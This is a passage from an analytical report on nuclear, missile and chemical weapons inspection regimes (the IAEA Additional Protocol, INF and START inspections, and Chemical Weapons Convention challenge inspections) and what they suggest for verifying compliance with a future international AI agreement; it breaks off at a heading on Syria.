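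Article 7 provides for managed access, an idea that came from the chemical weapons negotiations. A state may ask for it to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or security requirements, or to keep inspectors from learning things that would help other countries build nuclear weapons. The state might cover a control panel or choose the inspectors' route through a building. The arrangements must still let the IAEA establish that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The permitted reasons do not include national security, for which the United States later obtained separate terms.

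The protocol also removes some administrative ways of obstructing a visit. The state has three months to reject a newly approved inspector, after which the appointment stands, and it must issue multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Otherwise, slow visa processing could delay a visit that requires only 24 hours' notice by several weeks.

These terms are more limited than those the Security Council imposed on Iraq. The IAEA can decide when to seek access without a vote of its Board, and is as free in this as UNSCOM was. But the protocol falls well short of anytime-anywhere access in where inspectors may go, what they may do there, how much notice they must give and what the state may withhold.

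### From a satellite image to a laboratory result

The right to take samples is useful because work with nuclear material releases microscopic particles that settle on walls, floors and equipment and are very hard to remove completely. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths and seal the cloths in bags. A laboratory then finds single particles and measures the proportions of different isotopes (forms of an element that differ in mass). Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, so a particle with a much higher share must have come from enrichment.

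The following example is invented. It concerns a country that has a protocol in force and a hall that it has not declared.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | An IAEA analyst notices a new hall in a satellite image, with heavy ventilation and its own electrical substation. Trade records suggest that the owner has bought equipment suited to enriching uranium. |
| 14 | The IAEA asks the state to explain. |
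| 44 | The state answers that the hall makes ball bearings, which does not account for the purchases. |
| 50, 10 a.m. | The IAEA gives written notice that it will take environmental samples in the hall. |
| 51, 10 a.m. | Inspectors enter with an escort, wipe the surfaces and leave. |
| 111 | The laboratories report particles with 4 percent uranium-235. |
| 141 at the latest | The IAEA informs the state of the result. |

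The protocol fixes only two of these intervals, the 24 hours between notice and entry and the 30 days for passing on a result. The others are assumptions, and the 60 days of laboratory work could easily be longer. The 24-hour notice is the most widely quoted figure in the protocol, but it makes up less than one percent of the time from image to result. If the IAEA had decided that a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, it could have skipped the request for an explanation and given notice on day 14, and the inspectors would have entered 36 days earlier.

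The IAEA has followed this route in Iran. After asking Iran for clarification, it sent inspectors to three undeclared places in 2019 and 2020, and they found uranium particles at all of them, as the IAEA (2024) reported to its Board. At two of the places the suspected work dated from the early 2000s, so the traces had lasted for well over a decade. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

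A case like this also depends on the laboratory's credibility. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission, as well as the IAEA's own at Seibersdorf in Austria. China, Russia and the United States all have laboratories in it. If several of these laboratories reached the same result independently, an accused state would find it hard to dismiss that result as one rival government's invention. A similar network for AI might have laboratories in rival countries examine the same chip or stored records.

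It is much less clear what an inspector would collect in a data center. A finished training run leaves no physical residue to sample, and the chips can be running something harmless an hour later. Any trace would have to be in logs or stored data, which the operator controls and can erase. A nuclear inspector loses fairly little evidence by giving 24 hours' notice, but an AI inspector could lose most of it, so the protocol's notice periods would be a poor model for an AI agreement.

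Nuclear and AI violations also differ in how fast they can happen. The IAEA plans its work by estimating how long each state would need to obtain material for a weapon by various routes, and it calls a route "near term" if it takes two years or less. A process that takes 111 days can still give useful warning on that scale, but a forbidden training run could be over within two days.

### How many states have accepted it

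According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The European Union's statement of June 2026 adds Guinea and Somalia, which would bring the total with a protocol to 146 if nothing else had changed. This is a large number for a voluntary and fairly intrusive instrument, though it took nearly three decades to reach.

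Many of the 47 states without a protocol in mid-2025 have little or no nuclear activity and have not got round to adopting one. Others have large programs or strong objections. For instance, the IAEA's lists of states with a protocol in force at the end of 2023 omit Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Brazil has argued that countries without nuclear weapons should not take on more obligations while the nuclear-armed states fail to disarm, and Egypt objects that Israel remains outside the NPT. Both objections are more about fairness than about inspections. An AI agreement that restricted newcomers while the leaders kept their advantage would probably face the same objections.

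The protocol considerably expands what the IAEA can conclude. For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA reports that *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. It says that without the protocol's measures it cannot give credible assurance that nothing is undeclared. With a protocol in force, it can eventually reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that *all* nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use. According to the latest figures from the European Union, 75 states have this conclusion and the evaluation continues for 63, so the process goes on long after a state signs.

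A state also benefits once the IAEA has reached the broader conclusion, because the agency can then reduce routine inspections at the state's declared facilities. It was doing this in 70 states in 2023. Iraq had no comparable incentive in the 1990s.

Inspectors use complementary access regularly but not often. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* (2019) gives a figure of 183 visits in 2018, up from 140 the year before. These made up about 6 percent of the 3,011 inspections and other field checks in 2018. The IAEA carried out slightly more field checks in 2024, over 3,150, so complementary accesses probably still number in the low hundreds a year. The 2018 figure does not distinguish visits to undeclared places from visits to an unopened shed on a well-known site, which are politically much easier. Even so, inspectors can ask to see a shed without provoking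 an international crisis, which was never true of special inspections.

Satellite images and samples do much of the remaining work. In 2023 the IAEA acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images and collected 600 environmental samples.

Exemptions for small nuclear programs have left gaps in inspection. Since the 1970s a state with little or no nuclear material has been able to sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspection procedures. The original version also suspended the IAEA's right to make special inspections. The Board tightened the text in 2005, but 13 states still had the old version in mid-2025, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them. Saudi Arabia, which is planning nuclear power plants, gave up its old version only in 2024. A country with few AI chips might receive a similar exemption and then build a large data center, so any exemption in an AI agreement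 would need to end automatically when the country's stock of chips passes a set level.

### What the nuclear-weapon states accepted

All five nuclear-weapon states have Additional Protocols. They had no duty to sign them, since the NPT lets them keep nuclear weapons and does not require them to accept safeguards. They signed mainly to answer a complaint from countries such as West Germany and Japan, whose nuclear companies did not want to bear the cost and exposure of inspection while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states avoided it.

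The nuclear-weapon states' underlying safeguards agreements are called voluntary offers. Each state lists civilian facilities that are open to inspection, and the IAEA selects some of them. The state can also withdraw material from safeguards. The IAEA therefore concludes in its annual statement only that the safeguarded material in the selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or was withdrawn as the agreements allow.

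The American protocol is the broadest of the five. It adopts the whole model text but adds an exclusion. The United States need not apply the protocol where doing so would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to locations and information associated with them. It may also use managed access to protect such activities, a purpose that Article 7 of the model text does not list. The United States alone decides what qualifies, and the protocol has no procedure for overruling it.

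Even with this exclusion, U.S. ratification was slow. The United States signed the protocol in 1998. The State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), a covering letter and analysis, recommended that the President send the protocol to the Senate, which approved it in 2004. The protocol came into force in January 2009, almost 12 years after the Board approved the model.

Part of the delay came from the need for a law on how foreign inspectors could enter private property. Officials must first seek the consent of the owner or operator, and without it they can ask a judge for a warrant. Under the U.S. Code, inspectors also cannot see financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the protocol requires access to them. Similar rules would matter a great deal for AI, because private companies own most of the large American data centers and inspectors might need to see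 those companies' research data.

Russia and China accepted narrower protocols, which mainly require them to report their nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that have no nuclear weapons. These reports help the IAEA detect a secret program in one of those countries, but the protocols do little to open Russian or Chinese sites to inspection.

Within nuclear inspection, these five protocols are the closest precedent for asking the states that lead in a technology to admit inspectors. They suggest that such states will accept some access to appear fair, but will choose the sites themselves and keep the right to exclude anything they consider a matter of national security. These restrictions do little to hinder the IAEA's work, because it is not trying to prove that the United States or China has no bomb. Inspectors under an AI agreement, however, would have to check whether both countries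 were keeping to limits on their own training runs. A data center that trains models for a defence ministry would clearly fall under an exclusion like the American one, and a government could claim the same exclusion for almost any frontier model.

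## How the United States proposed anytime-anywhere inspection and then withdrew it

The United States twice asked the Soviet Union for something close to anytime-anywhere access, years before it exempted its own national security activities from the Additional Protocol. In chemical weapons talks from 1984 and medium-range missile talks in 1987, American negotiators demanded short-notice inspections of suspected sites, with no right of refusal for the host. Both times, Soviet leaders came to accept the idea, and the United States then asked for less. These two retreats are the best evidence on whether rival powers would grant each other such access, though there is more than one possible explanation for them.

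### Three inspections or seven

The two governments had bargained over inspections long before, in early 1963, when they were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors, but every visit would also be a chance to spy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and War on the Rocks notes that neither came from a technical expert.

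A hypothetical example shows roughly how much the gap between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose instruments record 70 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose among them at random. Three inspections would have about a 20 percent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have about a 42 percent chance. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, and even a 20 percent chance might deter a cautious government. The gap therefore mattered, but neither side could prove that its number was right. They also disagreed about how the inspections would work, and the treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

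A quota for data center inspections would need a similar judgment, because nobody knows how many suspicious buildings analysts would find each year.

### The demand for access to any site

In April 1984 President Ronald Reagan signed a secret directive, the White House's *U.S. Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons* (1984), which records his decision to propose anywhere-anytime challenge inspection of military sites and other sites that a government owned or controlled. (In a challenge inspection, one party to a treaty asks for a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another party's territory.) The directive also ordered officials to find ways of protecting sensitive sites unrelated to chemical weapons, so the administration saw the risk to American secrets from the start.

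Vice-President George H. W. Bush presented the American draft treaty two weeks later in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum of 40 countries. He called the new procedure an "open invitation". He argued that chemical weapons are easy to hide and that the plants that make them look much like ordinary chemical factories, so no ban could work unless states also opened undeclared sites. According to the Conference's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he admitted that this openness would burden every country, including his own, and said that the United States was willing to accept that burden.

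The draft would have opened less of the United States to inspection than it appeared to. It covered facilities that a government owned or controlled, which included practically all industry in the Soviet Union but excluded private chemical companies in the United States. Soviet critics objected to the imbalance. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes* quotes Viktor Issraelyan, the chief Soviet negotiator, as complaining in July that the draft had created "major and hopeless tangles".

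The missile talks concerned intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had agreed in principle in October 1986 that each side would keep 100 warheads on the longer-range missiles in this class, with none in Europe. In March 1987 the United States proposed short-notice inspections of declared sites and of any other site it suspected.

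An American official told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*) that the host country would have no right to refuse an inspection. Soviet inspectors could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters, but the United States would then ask to see the KGB's, so the official expected both sides to hold back. Washington also proposed that each country station about 200 people at the other's missile facilities.

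Few American officials expected Moscow to accept the whole package. But in April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a verification system that went further than the American one, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). In August Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Geneva conference that his government would accept mandatory challenge inspection for chemical weapons too. Until then, Soviet refusal had been one of the main obstacles to a chemical ban, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *New Soviet proposals on chemical weapons and arms in space*.

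### The retreat over missiles

The Soviet offers alarmed parts of the American government. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, told reporters in early August 1987 that the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories was dividing the intelligence agencies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987) reported that the plans under discussion included challenge inspections at two hours' notice and that some agencies wanted exemptions.

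A few weeks later Time magazine wrote that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had resisted the American proposal because they feared that Moscow might agree to it. A Pentagon official told Time that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a missile plant owned by the defence contractor Martin-Marietta "drove our people up the wall". Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger warned that Moscow could use inspections to acquire technology unrelated to the treaty. Such plants were privately owned, and Senator Dale Bumpers thought Congress would have to pass a law before Soviet inspectors could enter them. These accounts mostly report what officials feared on the contractors' behalf, and the contractors' own views are harder to find.

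On 25 August American negotiators presented a much narrower plan that limited challenge inspections to a few facilities and dropped the resident inspectors at missile factories. The State Department denied that it had softened its position. Gorbachev had agreed in July to eliminate the whole class of missiles, so neither side would keep the 100 warheads. The department's spokeswoman, Phyllis Oakley, told reporters that there would be far fewer opportunities to cheat once the missiles and everything that supported them had gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. Her argument is reasonable, because finding a single missile proves a violation of a total ban, whereas inspectors enforcing a limit have to know how many missiles there are.

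The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), an official history that the agency's staff prepared for the Senate, also links the original demand to the 100 warheads, but it gives a second reason for dropping the demand. It says any right of inspection would have been reciprocal, so officials weighed its benefits against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property in the United States. They decided that something short of "anywhere, anytime" served American interests better.

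Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's senior arms control advisers, said much the same in a speech a week after the two leaders signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. The speech is among the papers released with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. He said that only anytime-anywhere inspection with no possibility of refusal could offer hope of a guarantee against that, and that it was not in American interests to give Soviet inspectors the same right.

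He thought the treaty could work without the guarantee. The United States would notice if the Soviet Union tested hidden missiles, trained troops to use them or maintained bases for them, and without testing, training and bases the missiles would have little military value. Hidden AI chips would be harder to dismiss on these grounds, because their owner could benefit from them as soon as a training run finished, without testing anything in the open.

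### Managed access and the retreat over chemical weapons

In the chemical talks, American officials had sought a total ban from the beginning, so they could not explain a retreat by pointing to a simpler treaty. Yet Soviet acceptance caused the same trouble in Washington. *Recent Progress Toward Chemical Disarmament*, an article by the American analyst Burck, describes some officials as having backed strict inspection terms because they felt sure that Moscow would refuse. Moscow had since adopted those terms, and the American military and intelligence agencies were arguing over them. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* of November 1988 still gave the 1984 draft as the basis for negotiations, but more than five years after Bush's speech, his administration had no detailed position on how far challenge inspections should reach.

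The difficulty was that a search for chemical weapons could turn into a search for other things. An inspector who enters a hangar to look for nerve gas also sees the aircraft. Cooper (1990), in *Inspections on Request*, writes that negotiators first imagined challenge inspections as dramatic measures of last resort and found their scope particularly hard to agree on. Cooper was a technical adviser to the British delegation, and Britain did much of the practical work on this problem.

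From the late 1980s British officials held practice challenge inspections at their own military sites, with one team playing the foreign inspectors while site staff tried to protect secrets. The staff put papers away, covered equipment, logged off computers and let the inspectors choose a random sample of rooms instead of seeing them all. Britain reported to the Geneva conference that, with preparation, inspectors could enter even very sensitive sites and settle a question about chemical weapons without learning much else. The exercises were a better test of how well sites could protect secrets than of how well inspectors could detect cheating, because the sites had no chemical weapons to hide.

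Negotiators came to call such methods managed access. In the hangar, for instance, the host might do three things:

- shroud the aircraft's sensors and cockpit, but let inspectors look underneath the wings
- restrict the visit to an agreed route, but open any container on it that could hold a chemical shell
- substitute an air sample from a locked room for a visit to the room itself.

Each step lets the host conceal something unrelated to chemical weapons and leaves the inspectors another way to check for such weapons. If the host also refused the air sample, it would be withholding evidence about compliance, and the inspectors would have to report that they could not reach a conclusion.

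The method works less well when the information a site wants to protect is also the evidence inspectors need. A chemical inspector loses little when staff log off their computers, but an AI inspector may need to know what those computers were doing. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI monitoring should use technical means to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and should let the inspected side check what inspectors collect and keep. The article calls this "filterability" and concedes that nobody knows whether it would work against a state determined to cheat.

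In July 1991 the United States, together with Australia, Britain and Japan, proposed a weaker form of challenge inspection. A party could still name any place, but the inspected state would have time to negotiate the boundary of the site. It could also limit or even withhold access inside that boundary if it made every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way. Six years later the Additional Protocol adopted a very similar formula for undeclared places.

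The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief against ratifying the treaty, lists dropping the "any time, anywhere" demand among the American concessions that sped up the talks. Negotiators finished the text in 1992. The treaty allows challenge inspections at any place, but with managed access.

### What Washington and Moscow granted each other

The INF Treaty still allowed far more inspection than any earlier agreement between the two countries. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to Brookings (2016), and each side's inspectors could watch the other side destroy its missiles. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, applied similar methods to long-range nuclear weapons.

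| | INF | START | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of inspection rights | 1988 to 2001 | 1994 to 2009 | 2011 to 2026 |
| Places | Listed missile bases and support sites | Listed bases and other facilities, and a few named factories | Listed bases and other facilities |
| Short-notice visits per side each year | 20, falling to 15 and then 10 | 15 to check declared numbers, 10 to count warheads | 10 at bases with deployed weapons, 8 at other sites |
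| Notice before the team reached the country | 16 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| What the host could conceal | Anything too small to hold a banned item | The design of a warhead, under a cover | The design of a warhead, under a cover |
| Permanent monitors at a factory | One factory on each side | Yes | None |

In all three treaties the two governments inspected each other, without an international agency or a vote. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* and found this arrangement in 95 percent of the bilateral cases.

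Short notice was hard to negotiate. The Soviet side first wanted time to prepare each site, and thought inspectors should only count the missiles the host showed them. It eventually accepted short notice and agreed that inspectors could look inside any structure on the site large enough to hide a missile, a missile stage or a launcher. Under the INF Treaty, the host knew at least 16 hours ahead that a team was coming. It learned which site the team had chosen only after the team landed, and then had nine hours to take the team there.

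The permanent monitors came back into the treaty late in the talks, at the Soviet Union's suggestion. In October 1987 Soviet officials disclosed that the first stage of the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty permitted, looked very much like that of the banned SS-20. They offered to let Americans watch the Votkinsk factory that assembled the SS-25. In return the United States opened a plant at Magna, Utah, where the contractor Hercules had made stages for a banned American missile. Each side could station 30 inspectors at the other's plant, scan every missile canister that left and open the end of eight canisters a year. Americans lived beside the Votkinsk factory for the treaty's full 13 years of inspections and stayed until 2009 under START.

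American missiles were also based in five allied countries, and Soviet inspectors could not enter those countries without their consent. The United States signed a separate agreement with all five. It would presumably need similar agreements for inspections of any American-owned data centers abroad.

Both sides used these rights heavily. The encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports more than 230 inspections in the INF Treaty's first year, when teams had to check the initial declarations. The two sides carried out more than a thousand inspections under START and 328 under New START. New START's quotas allowed 324 in its first nine years, so the two sides used nearly every visit they were allowed.

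The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 over a Russian missile that it considered a violation. Both sides halted New START's inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume and complained that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The United States responded by withholding inspections and data from Russia, but this did not get American inspectors back into Russian bases. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

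### Reciprocity or a simpler treaty?

The State Department said the United States withdrew the proposal because a total ban on the missiles needed less inspection than a limit on them. A less innocent possible explanation is that leading powers give up the idea of unlimited access as soon as it would apply to them.

Some of the evidence supports the State Department. The demand for suspect-site inspections was part of a plan that let each side keep 100 warheads, and Washington dropped the demand within weeks of Gorbachev's agreement to keep none. When the similarity between the SS-20 and the SS-25 created a new need for monitors, the United States admitted Soviet inspectors to a contractor's missile plant, even though a very similar prospect had upset the Pentagon in August. The United States could tolerate foreign inspectors at a sensitive site if it knew in advance which site they would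 visit and what they would see.

START is harder to explain this way. Nitze said in 1987 that the treaty would need suspect-site inspections because it limited weapons without banning them, and Moscow had already accepted such inspections in principle. Yet the final treaty allowed them only at a few named factories. A party could request a special visit to any other place, but the other party could decline.

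The chemical talks are the strongest evidence for the less flattering explanation. The aim was a total ban in both 1984 and 1991, and chemical weapons had not become harder to hide. Bush had called inspection of undeclared sites indispensable, and his administration then proposed to weaken it. The British exercises had meanwhile shown that inspectors could answer some questions through managed access, which was less intrusive, and this may account for part of the change. But the objections in Washington were about American secrets, and they grew once Soviet acceptance made the inspections a real possibility.

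Much of the American government may also never have wanted the inspections it asked for. According to a 2012 article in The Foreign Service Journal, some of Reagan's officials hoped to prevent any INF agreement and argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections because they were unrealistic. The United States then withdrew the proposal before anyone could find out whether Gorbachev's military would have opened every site. The two episodes are therefore better evidence of what the United States would grant than of what the Soviet Union would have granted.

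A CIA official questioned the whole approach in an internal note to the agency's leaders (CIA, 1985), asking why the United States would want limits so sweeping or detailed that it could not check them without on-site inspection, when the other side was so large and secretive. The draft AI agreements contain limits of this kind. They would leave most large data centers running and restrict what the chips inside may do, so they resemble START more than the INF Treaty. By Nitze's reasoning, they would need the wider access that the United States twice decided not to give.

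## The chemical weapons challenge inspection: how it would run and why no state has requested one

The challenge inspection of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the widest right of inspection that China, Russia and the United States have all accepted by treaty. The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It took effect in April 1997 and had 193 parties by about 2020. Any party can ask for inspectors to visit any place in another party's territory, declared or undeclared, and the host has no right to refuse. *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017) points out that terms like these can make a treaty harder to ratify.

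No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. Tucker's 2002 report on a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, found no request in the convention's first five years. Around 2020, Greengarden was still arguing for a first request in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. No later request seems to have become public, and a secret one is unlikely because every request goes to dozens of governments.

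The Convention's other inspections are routine, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, had carried out about 6,600 of them at declared sites by October 2017. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, work under a Director-General. An Executive Council of 41 member states oversees compliance from day to day, and a Conference of all the parties makes the final decisions.

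### From the request to the gate

Article IX of the Convention gives states parties the right to request a challenge inspection, and Part X of the Verification Annex sets the timetable. The table shows the latest times that Part X allows at an undeclared site, using an invented example in which the inspectors land at 8 a.m. on a Monday.

| Hours after landing | Example | What must have happened |
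|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before | Sunday, 8 p.m. | The Director-General has told the host which site the inspectors will visit. |
| 0 | Monday, 8 a.m. | The team lands at the point of entry, usually an international airport. |
| 12 | Monday, 8 p.m. | The host has begun to record every vehicle that leaves the site. |
| 24 | Tuesday, 8 a.m. | The host has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another. |
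| 36 | Tuesday, 8 p.m. | The inspectors have reached the perimeter and begun to watch the exits. |
| 108 | Friday, 8 p.m. | The inspectors have gone inside. |
| 192 | Tuesday, 8 a.m. | The inspectors have finished, unless the host agreed to give them longer than 84 hours. |

A state starts the process by sending a request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. In the request, the state specifies the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the observer it wants to send. It also identifies the rules it thinks the other state may be breaking and provides "all appropriate information" on which its concern is based. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that it is complete and starts to assemble a team.

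The requesting state can leave the site's location out of its request and supply it only when the Director-General needs it to notify the host. Tucker recommends doing so because anything that goes to the Council is likely to leak. The Convention also sets no standard of proof. A "concern" is enough, and the requesting state doesn't have to reveal its sources.

The Director-General may not choose inspectors who are nationals of the requesting state or the inspected state. The requesting state's observer may advise the team and stay in touch with that state's embassy throughout the inspection. The inspected state can turn the observer away, but the final report will record the refusal.

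The team must arrive as quickly as possible, but the OPCW has no aircraft of its own, so the speed depends on airlines. In the scenario at Tucker's workshop, a team of 30 with six tonnes of equipment had to reach a country with two flights a day from Amsterdam, each with ten free seats. A third of the team would have had to leave a day after the others.

The next dispute is likely to be over the perimeter, the line around the area to be inspected. The requesting state draws the first version, at least 10 metres outside any building. The host may propose an alternative, but Part X requires it to include the whole of the requested area, so the host can only make the area bigger. A bigger area can still help a host that is cheating, because it keeps inspectors further from the building they care about during the wait and has more places to hide things. If the two sides cannot agree within 72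 hours of the team reaching the site, the host's version is used. The 108-hour limit on access is the sum of those 72 hours and the 36 hours allowed for the journey from the airport.

Exit monitoring is meant to stop the host from emptying the site during the delay. For about the first day, the only monitoring is the host's own record of vehicles leaving, which Tucker says the OPCW regards as worthless. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can photograph traffic, search departing vehicles, subject to managed access, and take samples of air, soil and waste water in a 50-metre-wide strip around the site. They may not search people or the private cars they leave in. During a practice inspection at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles drove out at the shift change, and the inspectors had to concentrate on tankers and trucks carrying drums.

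At an undeclared site, where a secret weapons plant is more likely to be, a host that uses all the time allowed has one day from the notice before anyone records what leaves, two days before inspectors watch the gates and five days before they enter. At a declared chemical factory or weapons store, the host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours and let it in after a briefing of no more than three hours. An undeclared site can stay closed four times as long.

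A five-day wait for access would be far too long for an AI agreement. A forbidden training run could finish well before inspectors got in, and an employee could carry the model out past them on a portable drive.

### The vote to block

The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The Council can do this only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention. The decision requires three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, and neither the requesting nor the accused state may take part.

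The rule counts all members, including absent ones and the two states barred from voting, so the inspection goes ahead if at least 11 members do not vote to block it. Suppose that both states in a dispute sit on the Council, and that 20 other members vote to stop the inspection, eight support it and 11 abstain. The inspection goes ahead. If it instead needed approval under the Council's ordinary rule for matters of substance, which requires two-thirds of all members, or 28, it would fail even if all 11 abstainers joined the eight supporters. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, does require approval, by at least 30 of the 51 members of its own council.

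The deadline also helps the inspectors. When Tucker's workshop met, many Council members' representatives were based in Brussels, and all of them would need instructions from their capitals within hours. If the Council does not meet in time, the team still leaves for the inspection, whereas under a rule requiring approval it could not. No member has a veto, so Russia or China could not protect an ally on its own, as either can in the UN Security Council.

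The rule makes it easy to start an inspection but doesn't help the Council reach a verdict. The inspectors send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office, show the host a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection and submit the final version within 30 days. The final report contains their factual findings and an assessment of how much access and cooperation they received. The Council then considers whether the host broke the Convention and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. If the requesting state did, it might have to pay part of the cost.

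Trapp, who was a technical adviser in the treaty negotiations and later worked at the OPCW for 13 years, infers from the voting rules that the Council can itself decide whether a state has complied (*Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2019). On this reading, a finding of violation needs 28 votes. An ally of the accused state would need 31 votes to stop an inspection, but could prevent a finding if only 14 members declined to support it.

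After a finding against a state, the Conference can restrict its rights under the Convention or recommend collective measures, and it can take a grave case to the UN Security Council, where the veto applies. Refusing the inspectors would start the same slow process. Tucker's workshop expected that a government with filled chemical shells in a building would almost certainly keep inspectors out of that building, because refusing would have milder consequences than being caught.

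### What inspectors could find out in 84 hours

Inside the perimeter, the two sides negotiate access to each place. The host may use the managed access methods that British officials had tried at their own military sites, including a random selection of rooms. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. A host that limits access must try to settle the concern some other way, as in the 1991 proposal.

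In the workshop's scenario, the host offered access to five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If one room contained the evidence, the inspectors would have had a one in three chance of entering it. Random selection works best for buildings that are all alike, such as a row of storage bunkers, and some participants thought it unsuitable for a laboratory. Several said the team should first have walked through the whole building with the doors open and then picked its five rooms.

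The inspectors would also be short of time. The 84 hours run day and night, and the team must collect a sample about 48 hours before the end to get the result before it leaves, so it has only a day and a half to decide what to sample. The OPCW estimated in 2002 that a team could collect and analyse at most seven samples on site. The host may also limit the analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the Convention's three "schedules", so a new or unlisted agent would not show up. The OPCW could send such a sample to an outside laboratory.

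Inspectors can also compare purchase orders, overtime sheets and production logs with what a plant is supposed to make. But the OPCW did not recruit forensic computing experts at that time, and the host could limit access to computer files. An AI inspectorate would need many such experts and the right to open those files.

### The American exceptions

Under Part X, the host must allow the greatest degree of access it can, but it may take account of its constitution's rules on property and searches. It may also take measures to protect national security. It may not use either provision to hide a violation.

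The United States has used this latitude extensively. If a site's owner does not consent to a challenge inspection, the US Code requires the government to obtain a criminal search warrant from a judge, based on probable cause. Routine inspections have a separate administrative warrant, for which the government gives the judge information on whether the choice of site was reasonable. Under the Convention, the accusing state needs only to state a concern and may withhold its intelligence. An American judge could therefore find that a request that meets the Convention's requirements does not establish probable cause.

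Tucker writes that a separate warrant would be needed for each owner who refuses access, and that most other countries' laws do not involve a magistrate. At a data center, one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and several more may rent the chips.

The larger exception is in the US Code's *National security exception* (2019), which allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. By contrast, a company that willfully obstructs an authorized inspection breaks the law. The Convention lets governments manage access to protect national security but not refuse it, so a presidential refusal would presumably breach the treaty while complying with American law.

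Nobody has tested these provisions. They would be awkward for Washington if another government refused inspectors on security grounds. They resemble the exclusion that the United States obtained from the Additional Protocol, so the United States has twice accepted an intrusive right of inspection while keeping the final decision for itself. A president would have at least as strong a motive to use such a power to keep inspectors out of a leading AI company's data center.

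### Accusations without requests

In the Convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it. In 2000 it publicly alleged that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of agent, which Iran denied. In January 2002 John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Geneva disarmament conference that challenge inspections were "a flexible and indispensable tool". But the United States did not request one in Iran. Tucker suspected that it did not want to expose the intelligence behind its accusation.

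Cuba accused the United States of breaking the Convention at its military base at Guantanamo Bay. Cuba could have requested an inspection there, because the right to request one covers places a party controls outside its own territory, but it did not do so either.

Russia has faced several accusations of using chemical weapons since 2018. In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to analyse samples. In 2021, 45 parties put formal questions to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and Russia responded with questions of its own. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine. Russia denied all the accusations. In each case the main physical evidence was outside Russia,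 in the victims' blood or on the battlefield. A challenge inspection would have required the accusers to name a particular laboratory or depot, and to expect that evidence would still be there when the inspectors got in.

### Syria and the case for a request

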